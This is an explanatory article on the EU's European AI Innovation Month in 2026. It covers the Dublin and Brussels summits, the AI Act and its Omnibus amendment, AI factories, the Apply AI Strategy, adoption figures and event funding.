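# European AI Innovation Month, October to November 2026

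## What was European AI Innovation Month?

European AI Innovation Month was a programme of conferences, exhibitions and smaller events about the use of artificial intelligence in Europe, held from 14 October to 17 November 2026. The European Commission led it in partnership with Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU at the time. The Commission's web page, *European AI Innovation Month*, gives the aim as discussing and showcasing how AI "is being developed and applied across EU industry sectors".

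The programme centred on three large summits. The International AI Summit opened it in Dublin, the AI in Science Summit followed there a day later, and the Apply AI Summit closed it in Brussels and online. In the weeks between, other organisations ran partner events, which the Commission listed in the official programme, and an online platform hosted a virtual exhibition meant to link the summits. The day before the closing summit, the Commission called this the "first" such month in a press release, *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake*.

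### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Commission announces the month at the AI Impact Summit | India |
| March | The Irish government announces that its own summit will open the month | Ireland |
| 13 April | The Irish government names the summit's venue and a new theme | Ireland |
| 27 May | Deadline for organisations to propose partner events | Online |
| 14 October | International AI Summit | Royal Dublin Society (RDS), Dublin |
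| 15 October | AI in Science Summit | Dublin |
| 16 October to 16 November | Period set aside for partner events | Across Europe and online |
| 17 November | Apply AI Summit | The EGG, Brussels, and online |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, made the first announcement in India, according to CADE's *European Commission announces AI Innovation Month for October–November 2026*. In a save-the-date notice titled *European AI Innovation Month*, the European Commission promised "4 weeks" of discussion, but the dates it gave add up to five weeks.

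In March, Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said that the Dublin summit would bring together over a thousand people under the theme "Enabling AI to Power European Growth" (*Ireland's International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month*, 2026). A month later, the department had a new theme, "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness" (*Harnessing AI*, 2026). Both themes are about the economy. Safety and public trust appeared lower down in both announcements, as conditions for pursuing the economic aims properly.

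The European Commission used its *Call for Partner Events* to invite members of the Apply AI Alliance, its forum for organisations interested in AI adoption, to propose conferences, workshops, webinars or hackathons for the weeks between the summits. Events had to concern AI innovation, adoption, skills, data or a related topic, and have a strong European dimension. A typical event was the LUMI AI Factory's *AI Lounge*, a series of four one-hour Friday sessions from 23 October to 13 November. Two centres, in Espoo, Finland, and Ostrava, Czechia, scheduled the sessions for people on site and online.

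The month's start and end were not sharply defined. The online platform for the Apply AI Summit stayed open until 20 November. CoordinaTEF, which coordinates the EU-funded facilities where companies can test AI products in real conditions, counted a forum in Porto that began on 13 October among its activities for the month. It then arranged a follow-up event in Brussels for 18 November, according to its *Europe's AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month*.

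### Who makes law in the EU, and why a summit cannot

Two public bodies backed the month, and neither can make EU legislation alone. The Commission proposes laws, runs programmes and enforces rules. Once it has proposed a law, the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments meet, have to agree on the text. The Council's *Timeline* of AI legislation calls these two institutions the EU's "co-legislators".

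Member states take turns holding the Council presidency, for six months each. Ireland's turn, its eighth and its first since 2013, began on 1 July 2026 and ends on 31 December. Irish ministers and officials chair most of the Council's meetings, look for compromises among the governments, and negotiate with the Parliament on the Council's behalf. This gives Ireland significant influence over what moves quickly and what waits, but no extra vote, no right to propose laws in the Commission's place, and no authority over other governments. Ireland also hosts many events as part of the presidency, including the International AI Summit.

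The law that changed Europe's AI rules in the summer of 2026 shows how EU lawmaking works. Lawyers and officials call it the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the AI Omnibus. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a law that amends existing rules in one go. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The member states agreed on their common position on 13 March 2026. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency before Ireland, then negotiated with the Parliament and reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026).

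The Parliament still had to vote before the text could become law, and it approved it on 16 June by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The text was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The whole process took about eight months, although the co-legislators were treating the file as urgent.

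A conference is not part of that sequence. Ministers and commissioners may attend one as speakers and guests, but the ministers are not meeting as the Council, there is no legal text before them, and the Parliament is not there to vote on one. The Irish government also chose who came to the opening summit, which was by invitation only, according to the government's *International AI Summit* site. People at such an event can persuade each other, make deals, launch political declarations and announce decisions that an institution already had the power to take. A commissioner can present a new funding scheme, for instance, but the money has to come from a budget that the Council and the Parliament have approved elsewhere.

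### The AI Act and the law that amended it

The main rules on AI in the EU come from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its basic idea is that duties should grow with risk. As set out in the European Commission's *AI Act*, there are four levels for AI systems:

- **Unacceptable risk.** These uses are illegal. The list has nine entries, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases.
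- **High risk.** These uses are legal, but the companies involved have to meet requirements. Examples are software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.
- **Limited risk.** Here the duties mostly concern transparency.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act leaves these systems alone, and most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

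A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The Council and the Parliament added it to the Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The obligations on developers of these models took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

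The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same August day, but the Omnibus postponed them less than a week before. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

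One reason for the delay was that the EU's harmonised technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act, so they matter a great deal to anyone preparing for it. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the high-risk standards in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

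How far the Omnibus loosened European regulation is debatable. Commentators in the National Law Review reasonably warned companies against reading it as a general pause. The existing bans and the rules for general-purpose models remained, and legislators added a ninth ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But for an ordinary business that uses AI to hire staff or assess customers, the postponed duties were the most important part of the law. Those duties were still more than a year away when delegates met in Dublin in October, and no part of the Act was scheduled to take effect during the month.

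### AI factories and AI gigafactories

Speakers on European AI policy often refer to "AI factories" and "gigafactories". Both are computing centres, and they differ mostly in size.

An AI factory is an EU-backed centre that gives companies, researchers and public bodies access to a supercomputer, data and support for AI work. In *Built for Purpose?*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, distinguishes AI factories from gigafactories by their computing power, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a processor common in AI data centres. The EU creates an AI factory by upgrading one of its public supercomputers with the equivalent of up to 25,000 H100s. A gigafactory would have the equivalent of at least 100,000 and would be used to train and run very large models. Europe had 19 AI factories by July 2026, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*,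 and the Commission wanted up to seven gigafactories, two more than it had previously planned.

Funding for these sites comes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. It opened the competition for gigafactories on 30 July 2026. According to the EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), consortia will build and operate the sites, and public authorities will buy computing time on them. The figure of 100,000 chips simplifies the size requirements. According to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*, the first phase for one category of three projects calls for no more than twice as many processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has, and the second for at least four times as many.

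AI factories such as LUMI, which ran the Friday sessions, were operating during the month, but gigafactories were still only planned. Bids for the gigafactories were originally due on 12 November, five days before the closing summit. On 22 October, the deadline was extended to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

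### Events with similar names

Dublin hosted two AI summits, a month apart. Ireland's enterprise ministry organised the first, the International AI Summit on 14 October, according to the *International AI Summit* page of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU. It brought together politicians, executives, researchers and investors, and formally launched European AI Innovation Month.

On 13 November the leaders of the EU's member states met in Dublin to discuss AI competitiveness, sovereignty and international governance. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had called the meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The European Council consists of presidents and prime ministers and has its own full-time president. It is separate from the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers and which Ireland was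 chairing. The leaders' meeting took place during European AI Innovation Month but was not one of its three flagship summits.

Press coverage added to the confusion. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) is about the November gathering, but readers could easily take its title to mean the October one. The headline of *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (Euronews, 2026) could describe either.

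The other source of confusion is a commercial conference in Brussels with almost the same name as the Irish summit. The events company Forum Global scheduled *The International AI Summit 26* for 2 December at a hotel on Avenue Louise, with the theme "AI in a Multipolar World". Forum Global has run similar conferences in the city for nine years and sells sponsorship for them. It had no role in launching the Commission's programme. Virkkunen was listed as a speaker at both summits.

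## What was the month meant to achieve for European policy and industry?

The organisers mainly wanted to move AI from research into use in companies and public services. In April 2026, Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment wrote of Europe's "shift from research to applied AI". In August, the Dublin Chamber of commerce notice *Ireland to launch European AI Innovation Month in Dublin* (2026) described the opening summit as having the same purpose.

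The European Commission also had an aim that was mostly about presentation. In its save-the-date notice, it promised a "coherent narrative covering political vision, research excellence, and industrial uptake". The three summits match those three subjects, in that order. According to a notice the Irish presidency posted with the European Internet Forum, a Brussels forum on digital policy, the organisers of the last summit would show European uses of AI that already relied on home-grown models and demonstrate their economic and social effects.

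Irish ministers also had national aims. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said in March the Dublin summit would show Ireland's leadership in using AI and attract investment, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, wanted to shape the European agenda and leave a "meaningful, lasting legacy".

Outsiders can check only some of these aims. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys companies every year on whether they use AI, so progress on the main aim can be measured, at least for business. Investment is measurable in principle, but the ministers named neither a sum nor a starting point, so almost any later project could count as a success. A coherent narrative and leadership have no obvious measure. Nobody set a numerical target for the month itself, such as how many companies it should persuade to take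 up AI.

### The change of theme in Dublin

Between March and April the Irish government changed its summit's theme from powering Europe's "growth" to revolutionising its "competitiveness". The new theme is about how Europe's economy fares against rivals rather than how fast it expands. The department presented it without mentioning the old theme or explaining the change.

The text around the theme changed too. In March, Burke had singled out small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as the companies that most needed to adopt AI. The April announcement did not mention them. It focused on what Europe would need to use AI widely, including computing power, sustainable energy, connectivity and talent, and promised sessions on particular economic sectors. The summit's direction changed less than its title, though, because the March announcement had already used the term "applied AI".

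On 28 April, a European Commission website on digital skills still listed the old theme. The same page wrongly described the month as an event held every April.

### From the AI Continent Action Plan to the Apply AI Strategy

The month grew out of two policy papers. The first, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (9 April 2025), declared the EU's ambition to become "a leading AI continent". It covered computing infrastructure, data, skills, the uptake of AI, and simpler rules.

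The second paper, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), developed the part about uptake. The Commission published it on 8 October 2025, together with a separate strategy for AI in science. The OECD's *EU Apply AI Strategy* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes the strategy as the Commission's most targeted effort to move the EU from developing AI to deploying it. The closing summit in Brussels marked the strategy's first anniversary.

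The strategy is a communication, so it sets out what the Commission intends to do but creates no legal duties for companies or governments. Before writing it, the Commission held 17 meetings with people from the sectors concerned. Some were large and open to anyone, such as one on transport in April 2025 with around 500 participants. The meeting on electronic communications was for about 25 experts, according to the strategy's annexes.

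The strategy centres on what the Commission calls an "AI first policy", under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution when they make decisions, weigh its benefits and risks, and build on European products where they can. The Commission also made promises for ten sectors and for the public sector. The table gives one example from each.

| Sector | One of the Commission's promises |
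|---|---|
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | Screening centres that use AI to detect cancer and heart disease earlier |
| Robotics | Projects that bring robot developers together with the industries that would use their machines |
| Manufacturing, engineering and construction | AI models for manufacturing, with companies pooling data through trusted third parties |
| Defence, security and space | Highly secure computing sites for training defence and space models |
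| Mobility, transport and automotive | A group of cities where self-driving vehicles would run as working services |
| Electronic communications | A platform where telecoms operators and their suppliers develop AI tools together |
| Energy | Models that forecast demand and help balance the system |
| Climate and environment | An open-source model of the Earth system for weather forecasts and "what-if" scenarios |
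| Agriculture and food | A platform where farmers can find AI tools that work together |
| Culture, creative industries and media | Small studios that specialise in virtual production with AI |
| Public sector | A shared collection of open-source tools for public administrations |

#### The money

The Commission said it was mobilising around €1 billion for the strategy. The money comes from existing EU funding programmes, notably Horizon Europe (research), the Digital Europe Programme (digital technology), EU4Health and Creative Europe, so the strategy mostly steers existing funds towards AI. For example, the project to bring generative AI into public administrations is funded through a Digital Europe call for proposals.

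The main text does not divide the billion among the eleven sectors. An even split would give each about €90 million, a modest sum for fields as large as healthcare or defence. The Commission expects its money to attract other investment, in amounts that vary by sector.

#### The instruments

Several measures apply across sectors. The main one for SMEs is a network of more than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that help companies with digital technology. The Commission has turned them into "Experience Centres for AI". It reasons that many small companies fear AI is too complicated or expensive, that most products on the market suit larger firms, and that small companies should get impartial advice.

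An AI Skills Academy is to offer workers practical courses tailored to particular jobs. The Frontier AI Initiative includes competitions for developers to build advanced open models, and the chosen projects get free time on the EU's supercomputers. The Commission also promised more help with the AI Act, because companies had told it that uncertainty about the law was slowing them down. It set up a service desk with an online compliance checker, and planned guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

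The last group of measures concerns oversight. The Apply AI Alliance is a forum where companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the strategy. The Commission later invited the Alliance's members to run partner events. An AI Observatory is to collect indicators of how AI affects each sector and the labour market.

#### Deadlines and results

The Commission set almost no deadlines or targets that the strategy could clearly miss. Two of the few items with dates in the main text were an updated description of the digital skills citizens need and a defence roadmap that the Commission had already announced elsewhere, both due at the end of 2025. It set no target for how many companies should adopt AI as a result of the strategy. The Observatory was to develop indicators first, and the Commission would later propose a target for AI investment.

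The fullest account of progress came in April 2026, when the Action Plan was a year old and the Apply AI Strategy six months old. The European Commission listed these milestones:

- 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas", which The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* explains are meant to widen access to the factories in more regions
- 76 expressions of interest in building AI gigafactories, covering 60 sites in 16 member states
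- an EU-India office to help with skills
- €1 billion earmarked to support the uptake of AI
- the network of AI screening centres in healthcare
- a "grand challenge" for developers of frontier AI
- European AI Innovation Month, then still six months away

Most of these are early steps. Earmarked money has only been set aside, and expressions of interest are not bids, as the later delay to the gigafactory competition showed. The AI Skills Academy was still in preparation, according to a Commission statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. The Commission had also promised a separate AI strategy for culture, and in the summer of 2026 it was still collecting evidence for one, with comments due by 11 September (European Commission's *Commission publishes call for evidence on an AI strategy*).

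Some work for the public sector was further along. Interoperable Europe's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan* (2026) announced a finished report on AI adoption in public administrations. But when the European Commission publicised the closing summit in November, it noted the strategy's anniversary without reporting what the strategy had achieved.

### How many companies use AI?

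In the latest EU-wide figures, Eurostat found that 20.0% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, 8.1% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2021, as reported in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, after barely growing in the previous two years.

The share of businesses using AI varies very widely between EU countries. Denmark led with 42%, followed by Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%), while Romania was last with 5.2%, behind Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%), according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The gap was also widening. Denmark's share rose by 14.5 percentage points in a year, according to Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025), and Bulgaria's by only about two. Use varies just as widely between sectors, with more than 60% of information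 and communication companies using AI, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

AI use also varies with company size. In Latvia, 62.9% of large companies used AI in 2026, against 28.8% of medium-sized and 15.3% of small ones (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026)). The Commission's strategy gives similar 2024 figures for all businesses (13.5%) and SMEs (12.6%), but this comparison hides the effect of size because SMEs make up the great majority of businesses.

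The EU aims for at least 75% of enterprises to use AI, big data or cloud computing by 2030. It set this target in the Digital Decade, a programme of digital goals that it adopted in 2022. A company needs to use only one of the three technologies to count, so the EU could reach the target with far fewer than 75% using AI.

Suppose, though, that AI alone had to reach 75%. The share would have to rise by 55 percentage points, from 20% to 75%, in the five years from 2025 to 2030:

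(75 − 20) ÷ 5 = 11 percentage points a year

The rise in 2025 was 6.5 points. If that pace continued, the share in 2030 would be 20 + (5 × 6.5) = 52.5%.

National figures for 2026 suggest that adoption is speeding up in some places. In Germany the share rose from 26% to 37%, the 11 points required, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rose by 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Latvia's rose by 6.3 points to 18.5%. These increases cannot be credited to the month. The Finnish figure, for instance, is for spring 2026, well before the Dublin summit.

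A Eurobarometer survey published for the month gave a much higher figure than Eurostat's. It found that 42% of SMEs and mid-caps (companies somewhat larger than SMEs) used AI or algorithmic management, which is the use of software to direct or assess workers, and that another 21% planned to, as reported in Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*. The 42% does not show that AI use had doubled since Eurostat's count, because the survey included algorithmic management and covered a different group of companies. The survey also found that much of the use was limited and experimental.

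No comparable yearly figure exists for public services, the other half of the main aim. In the strategy, the European Commission cited a survey in which 52% of the public managers interviewed said their administration had already introduced at least one AI system.

### Is slow adoption Europe's main problem?

The Commission argues for concentrating on adoption because few European companies use AI, even though Europe has a strong industrial base and many start-ups. If more companies used it, they could produce more with the same staff, and an economy can gain in this way even from technology invented elsewhere.

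*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, provides some evidence for the link with productivity. It found that higher AI use went together with higher labour productivity, most strongly for image recognition and process automation. Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes lasting differences between the groups compared, such as one country having always been richer than another. This method cannot rule out that businesses doing well for other reasons also buy more AI. SMEs lagged behind larger companies in every country studied, which supports the strategy's focus on SMEs.

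The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society groups and advises the EU institutions, backed the strategy in January and called for swift action, especially for SMEs (EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026)). On 30 November, after the Innovation Month had ended, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan for getting AI from research into factories in months instead of years. The plan is not binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)).

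A survey reported in Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026) found that most EU firms used generative AI, but only 21% of those users had seen benefits so far. Many expected AI to cut their costs rather than raise their sales. Adoption was already rising quickly before the Apply AI Strategy, which weakens the case that companies mainly lacked encouragement.

The rival view is that Europe's deeper problem is supply, because it has too little computing power and capital and too few advanced models of its own. Faster adoption could then make matters worse, because the quickest way for a company to start using AI is often to buy an American product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, made this argument in *The Apply AI Strategy*, which it published soon after the Commission's strategy appeared. It objected that the Commission often spoke of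 "European solutions" but did not make EU funding conditional on buying them, so taxpayers might subsidise the spread of foreign AI. The alliance's members would profit from such a condition, but the alliance is correct that the strategy contains no general rule of this kind.

The Commission shares much of this worry. It presented the strategy as part of a push to rely less on American and Chinese technology, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "I want the future of AI to be made in Europe" (Cyprus Mail's *EU rolls out $1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI* (2025)). The strategy warns that others could use Europe's dependence on foreign AI as a weapon. Nine months later, Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the EU as still dependent on American models.

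The two views are compatible up to a point, since companies that adopt AI create demand that European developers need. They conflict when a hospital or manufacturer finds that the best product is foreign. The Commission wants it to adopt AI quickly and also to prefer European suppliers, and the strategy does not settle which should come first.

Virginia Dignum, a researcher on responsible AI, rejects "AI first" as a starting point. In *Apply AI*, Dignum (2026) argued that an organisation should first ask what it is trying to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is the right means. Dignum acknowledged that the strategy mentions weighing benefits and risks, but argued that a default in favour of AI puts the burden of proof on people who have doubts. The share of companies using AI goes up whether or not the use was worthwhile, so adoption figures do not show whether Dignum's objection is right.

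## Who organised the month, who paid, and what did partners add?

The European Commission organised the month as a whole, and Irish public bodies ran the two summits that opened it. The Commission described the Irish presidency as a joint organiser in its save-the-date notice, but the two divided the work fairly clearly. The Commission ran the website, selected the partner events, offered the online platform and held the closing summit, while Irish government departments took charge in Dublin. A Council presidency has no organisation of its own, so "the Irish presidency" here means ordinary departments doing extra work for six months.

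| Summit | Organisers | How people could attend |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Summit, 14 October | Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, with two state agencies | By invitation, with a public live stream |
| AI in Science Summit, 15 and 16 October | Ireland's Department of Further and Higher Education, Research, Innovation and Science, with the Commission, University College Dublin and Research Ireland | Free of charge, after registering interest |
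| Apply AI Summit, 17 November | The Commission's AI Office | In Brussels or online |

### The three summits

The International AI Summit was an Irish government event with Commission guests. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's website for the summit names the Government of Ireland as the convenor, above portraits of the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, and the two enterprise ministers, Peter Burke and Niamh Smyth. Two members of the Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the Irish commissioner for justice and consumer protection, appear further down among the speakers. Carolan (2026) reports in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* that the government also used the day for national business, including the launch of a start-up incubator and a cabinet subcommittee.

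Ireland's research ministry was the official organiser of the AI in Science Summit, and University College Dublin and Research Ireland, the state's research funding agency, coordinated it, according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *AI in Science Summit 2026 (AIS26)*. The university also hosted the summit, as it told its graduates in *UCD and Ireland’s Presidency of the Council of Europe*. (That title names the wrong institution. Ireland was chairing the Council of the EU, and the Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation.) The summit lasted two days, although the Commission's page on the month lists only the first.

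The scientific organisations that helped to develop the programme included ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers; CERN, the particle physics laboratory; and EASSH, an alliance for the social sciences and humanities. ELLIS's event listing, *AIS26*, describes the summit as "a flagship conference of the European Commission", so the Commission was more closely tied to this event than to the one the day before.

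It is less clear which part of the Commission was involved in 2026. The most likely candidate is its research department, DG RTD, which organised the first AI in Science conference in 2025 with the presidency at the time, according to *Presidency Event (conference) on AI in Science 2025* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

The Commission's AI Office organised the closing summit. The office also supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, so it was both encouraging companies to use AI and enforcing part of the law on it.

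### What is known about the cost

Only one figure for the cost of the month is public, and it covers part of one summit. In answer to a parliamentary question from Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats member of the Irish parliament, the government said on 29 September 2026 that it had allocated €341,000 to the International AI Summit from the state's budget for the presidency. Carolan reported the figure on the day of the summit. Two other state agencies contributed, but the government did not disclose how much.

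The €341,000 is therefore a minimum, and it was set aside two weeks beforehand rather than being a final bill. The department had said that over a thousand people would come, so the presidency money works out at no more than about €340 a head. This seems low for a conference with an exhibition floor, oversized screens and a live dance show, so the agencies may have paid a substantial share.

It was also a very small part of what Ireland spent on its presidency. All the presidency's events together would cost between €165 million and €185 million, according to Finn (2026), in *The EU Presidency is coming to town*. The known allocation for the summit is about 0.2% of that:

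€341,000 ÷ €165 million = 0.21%

€341,000 ÷ €185 million = 0.18%

The presidency-wide estimate leaves out security. Delegates at the summit went through two layers of security and identity checks. It is unclear whether the €341,000 covered any of that, or the working time of the civil servants who planned the event. Ireland's budget for 2026 gave individual departments money for both staff and other presidency costs.

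Irish taxpayers paid because the EU splits the costs of a presidency between the Council's budget and the country holding it. That country must cover what the Council's budget doesn't, particularly for informal meetings, seminars, and social and cultural events, and can decide how to fund it. The Council's secretariat explained this in guidance from 2021, which Ireland attached to its own sponsorship rules.

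No comparable figure has emerged for the AI in Science Summit. The Commission supported its predecessor, the 2025 conference, with a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It named the presidency, usually acting through a ministry, as the beneficiary and awarded the money without an open competition, which EU financial rules allow in certain cases. The resulting project, described in CORDIS's *Launching the AI in Science Conference 2025*, had a coordinator in Copenhagen and was funded through a coordination and support grant. It is unclear whether the Irish organisers received a similar grant in 2026.

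The cost of the Apply AI Summit and the online platform is also unknown. The Commission would normally pay for both from its own budget, but no contract with a venue or supplier has been found.

### Could companies sponsor the summits?

Ireland's government decided not to seek commercial sponsors for the central running costs of its presidency events, according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Transparency* page. It allowed limited sponsorship beyond those costs, for instance of hospitality or venues, under rules set out in the presidency's *Guidelines for Sponsorship in Ireland during Ireland’s Presidency*.

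Under these rules, sponsors could lend staff, supply goods or services, or provide products for participants to take away, but they could not give money. Such help counted as sponsorship if it was worth at least €5,000, including VAT, and the company received agreed publicity in return. That publicity could include a mention on the presidency website, controlled use of the presidency logo and possibly the company's branding at the venue. Sponsors could not sell or actively promote products at the event, and their support was not to give them any advantage in later bids for public contracts.

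The rules also required a department to notify the foreign ministry early, sign a written agreement and keep records for auditors. The model form for those records has fields for the projected cost of the event and how the department, the sponsor and others would divide it. If the enterprise department had a sponsor for the International AI Summit, its files should contain the total cost missing from the public record.

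The government promised to publish any sponsorship agreements on the Transparency page. In June 2026, four months before the summit, the page listed none.

It is harder to tell whether the exhibition at the summit counted as sponsorship. In its April announcement, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) promised an "Innovation spotlight exhibition space" for new AI products. Carolan saw robots, Meta's smart glasses, racks of quantum computing equipment and tote bags with company logos there. Companies that exhibit their own products are promoting them, which the rules forbid sponsors to do. The department presumably did not treat exhibitors as sponsors, and tote bags worth less than €5,000 would have fallen below the threshold anyway. A company could therefore gain a good deal of visibility at the summit without appearing in any register of sponsors. It is not known whether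 exhibitors paid for their space.

The rules were also weaker for some of the other organisers. They directly bound government departments and agencies, including Research Ireland, but other public bodies, probably including University College Dublin, were only invited to take them into account.

### Partner events

In its call for proposals, the European Commission promised the chosen partner events a place on a joint web page and publicity through news items and social media. It did not organise the events or offer to pay for them. Organisations applied by filling in a short survey.

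The conditions were easy to meet. The list of topics was broad, and an event could meet the requirement for a "strong European dimension" by involving an EU institution, a member state, an EU-funded project or participants based in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). On a generous reading, almost any AI conference held in Europe would qualify.

The deadline of 27 May fell almost five months before the first possible date, 16 October. The Commission addressed organisations that were already "planning a relevant conference" or a similar event, so it was mostly collecting events that would have happened anyway. This fills a programme cheaply and can bring a small workshop an audience it would not otherwise reach. It would also make the number of partner events a poor measure of the new activity the month created.

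The Commission published the selected events on an online map and in a downloadable spreadsheet. Its page on the month gives no total and no breakdown by country or type of event. The call included no request for organisers to report attendance or results afterwards.

The LUMI AI Factory's Friday sessions easily met these conditions. But the organisers of the EU's testing facilities used the month's name for events in Porto and Brussels that began outside the dates set for partner events. An organisation's statement that its event was part of the month is therefore weak evidence that the Commission selected the event.

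#### Ireland's associated events

Ireland had a separate label, "associated events", for outside events connected with its presidency. *Associated Events for Ireland's Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2026) sets out the arrangements. Outside bodies organised and funded these events, which were exempt from the sponsorship rules, including the ban on cash from sponsors.

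One of them was the Irish Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science, held at University College Dublin on 15 and 16 October. It ran alongside the AI in Science Summit with support from the Rinn AI Centre, according to EasyChair's *AICS 2026*, the listing through which researchers submitted papers. The conference was in its 34th edition, so neither the presidency nor the month created it, but the shared timing made it easier for researchers to attend both events. Its first day was too early to be part of the Commission's partner programme.

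The European Commission's website on digital skills directed readers to a third list of events, the Apply AI Alliance's calendar, where members could post their own events. Anyone counting the month's activities would have to decide which of these lists to use and check for events that appear on more than one.

### The online platform

The European Commission's Virtual Conference Platform was supposed to connect the month's events. The Commission described it as an "immersive, fair-style virtual environment", meaning a website laid out like a trade fair. Its main feature was a virtual exhibition of innovative projects. The exhibition was meant to outlast any single summit, so people could in theory discover a project in October and still be in contact with its developers when the Brussels summit began. The Commission also hoped to reach people who would not travel to Dublin or Brussels.

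DG SCIC, the Commission department that provides interpreters and helps to organise conferences, probably handled at least the registration. The platform's registration address contains the department's abbreviation.

The platform's role was clearest at the closing event, the Apply AI Summit. The summit ran from 08:00 to 18:00, and the platform combined its physical and online parts, according to Ideal-ist's notice *Apply AI Summit*. Ideal-ist is a network that advises applicants for EU digital research funding.

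It was less closely connected to the opening summit. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU streamed the International AI Summit live on its own website through YouTube, where anyone could watch without registering on the Commission's platform. A shared exhibition could still link the events, but only for people who looked for it.

The Commission's descriptions of the platform contain no figures for registrations, visits, exhibitors or contacts made. A count of registrations would be hard to interpret because it would include people who signed up only to watch the Brussels summit. Visits between 17 October and 16 November, when no flagship summit was taking place, would be a better test of whether the platform kept people talking to each other.

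## What happened at the International AI Summit in Dublin?

The International AI Summit was a day of speeches and panels, mostly about how Europe could profit from AI. But Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of the AI company Google DeepMind, told delegates that the year's hacking incidents involving AI were "early warning shots", and newspapers in Pakistan, Paraguay and Uruguay reported his warning. The Irish government also launched a start-up initiative and a cabinet committee on AI that day.

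### The programme

The summit was due to start at 09:00 on 14 October in the RDS. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU divided the discussions into three themes:

- **Applied AI and sectoral value creation.** How organisations already use AI in healthcare, life sciences, financial services, manufacturing, agriculture and public services.
- **Infrastructure.** The computing power, semiconductors, quantum technologies, digital connections and sustainable energy that Europe would need.
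- **The AI opportunity ahead.** Newer developments, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and how AI is changing work.

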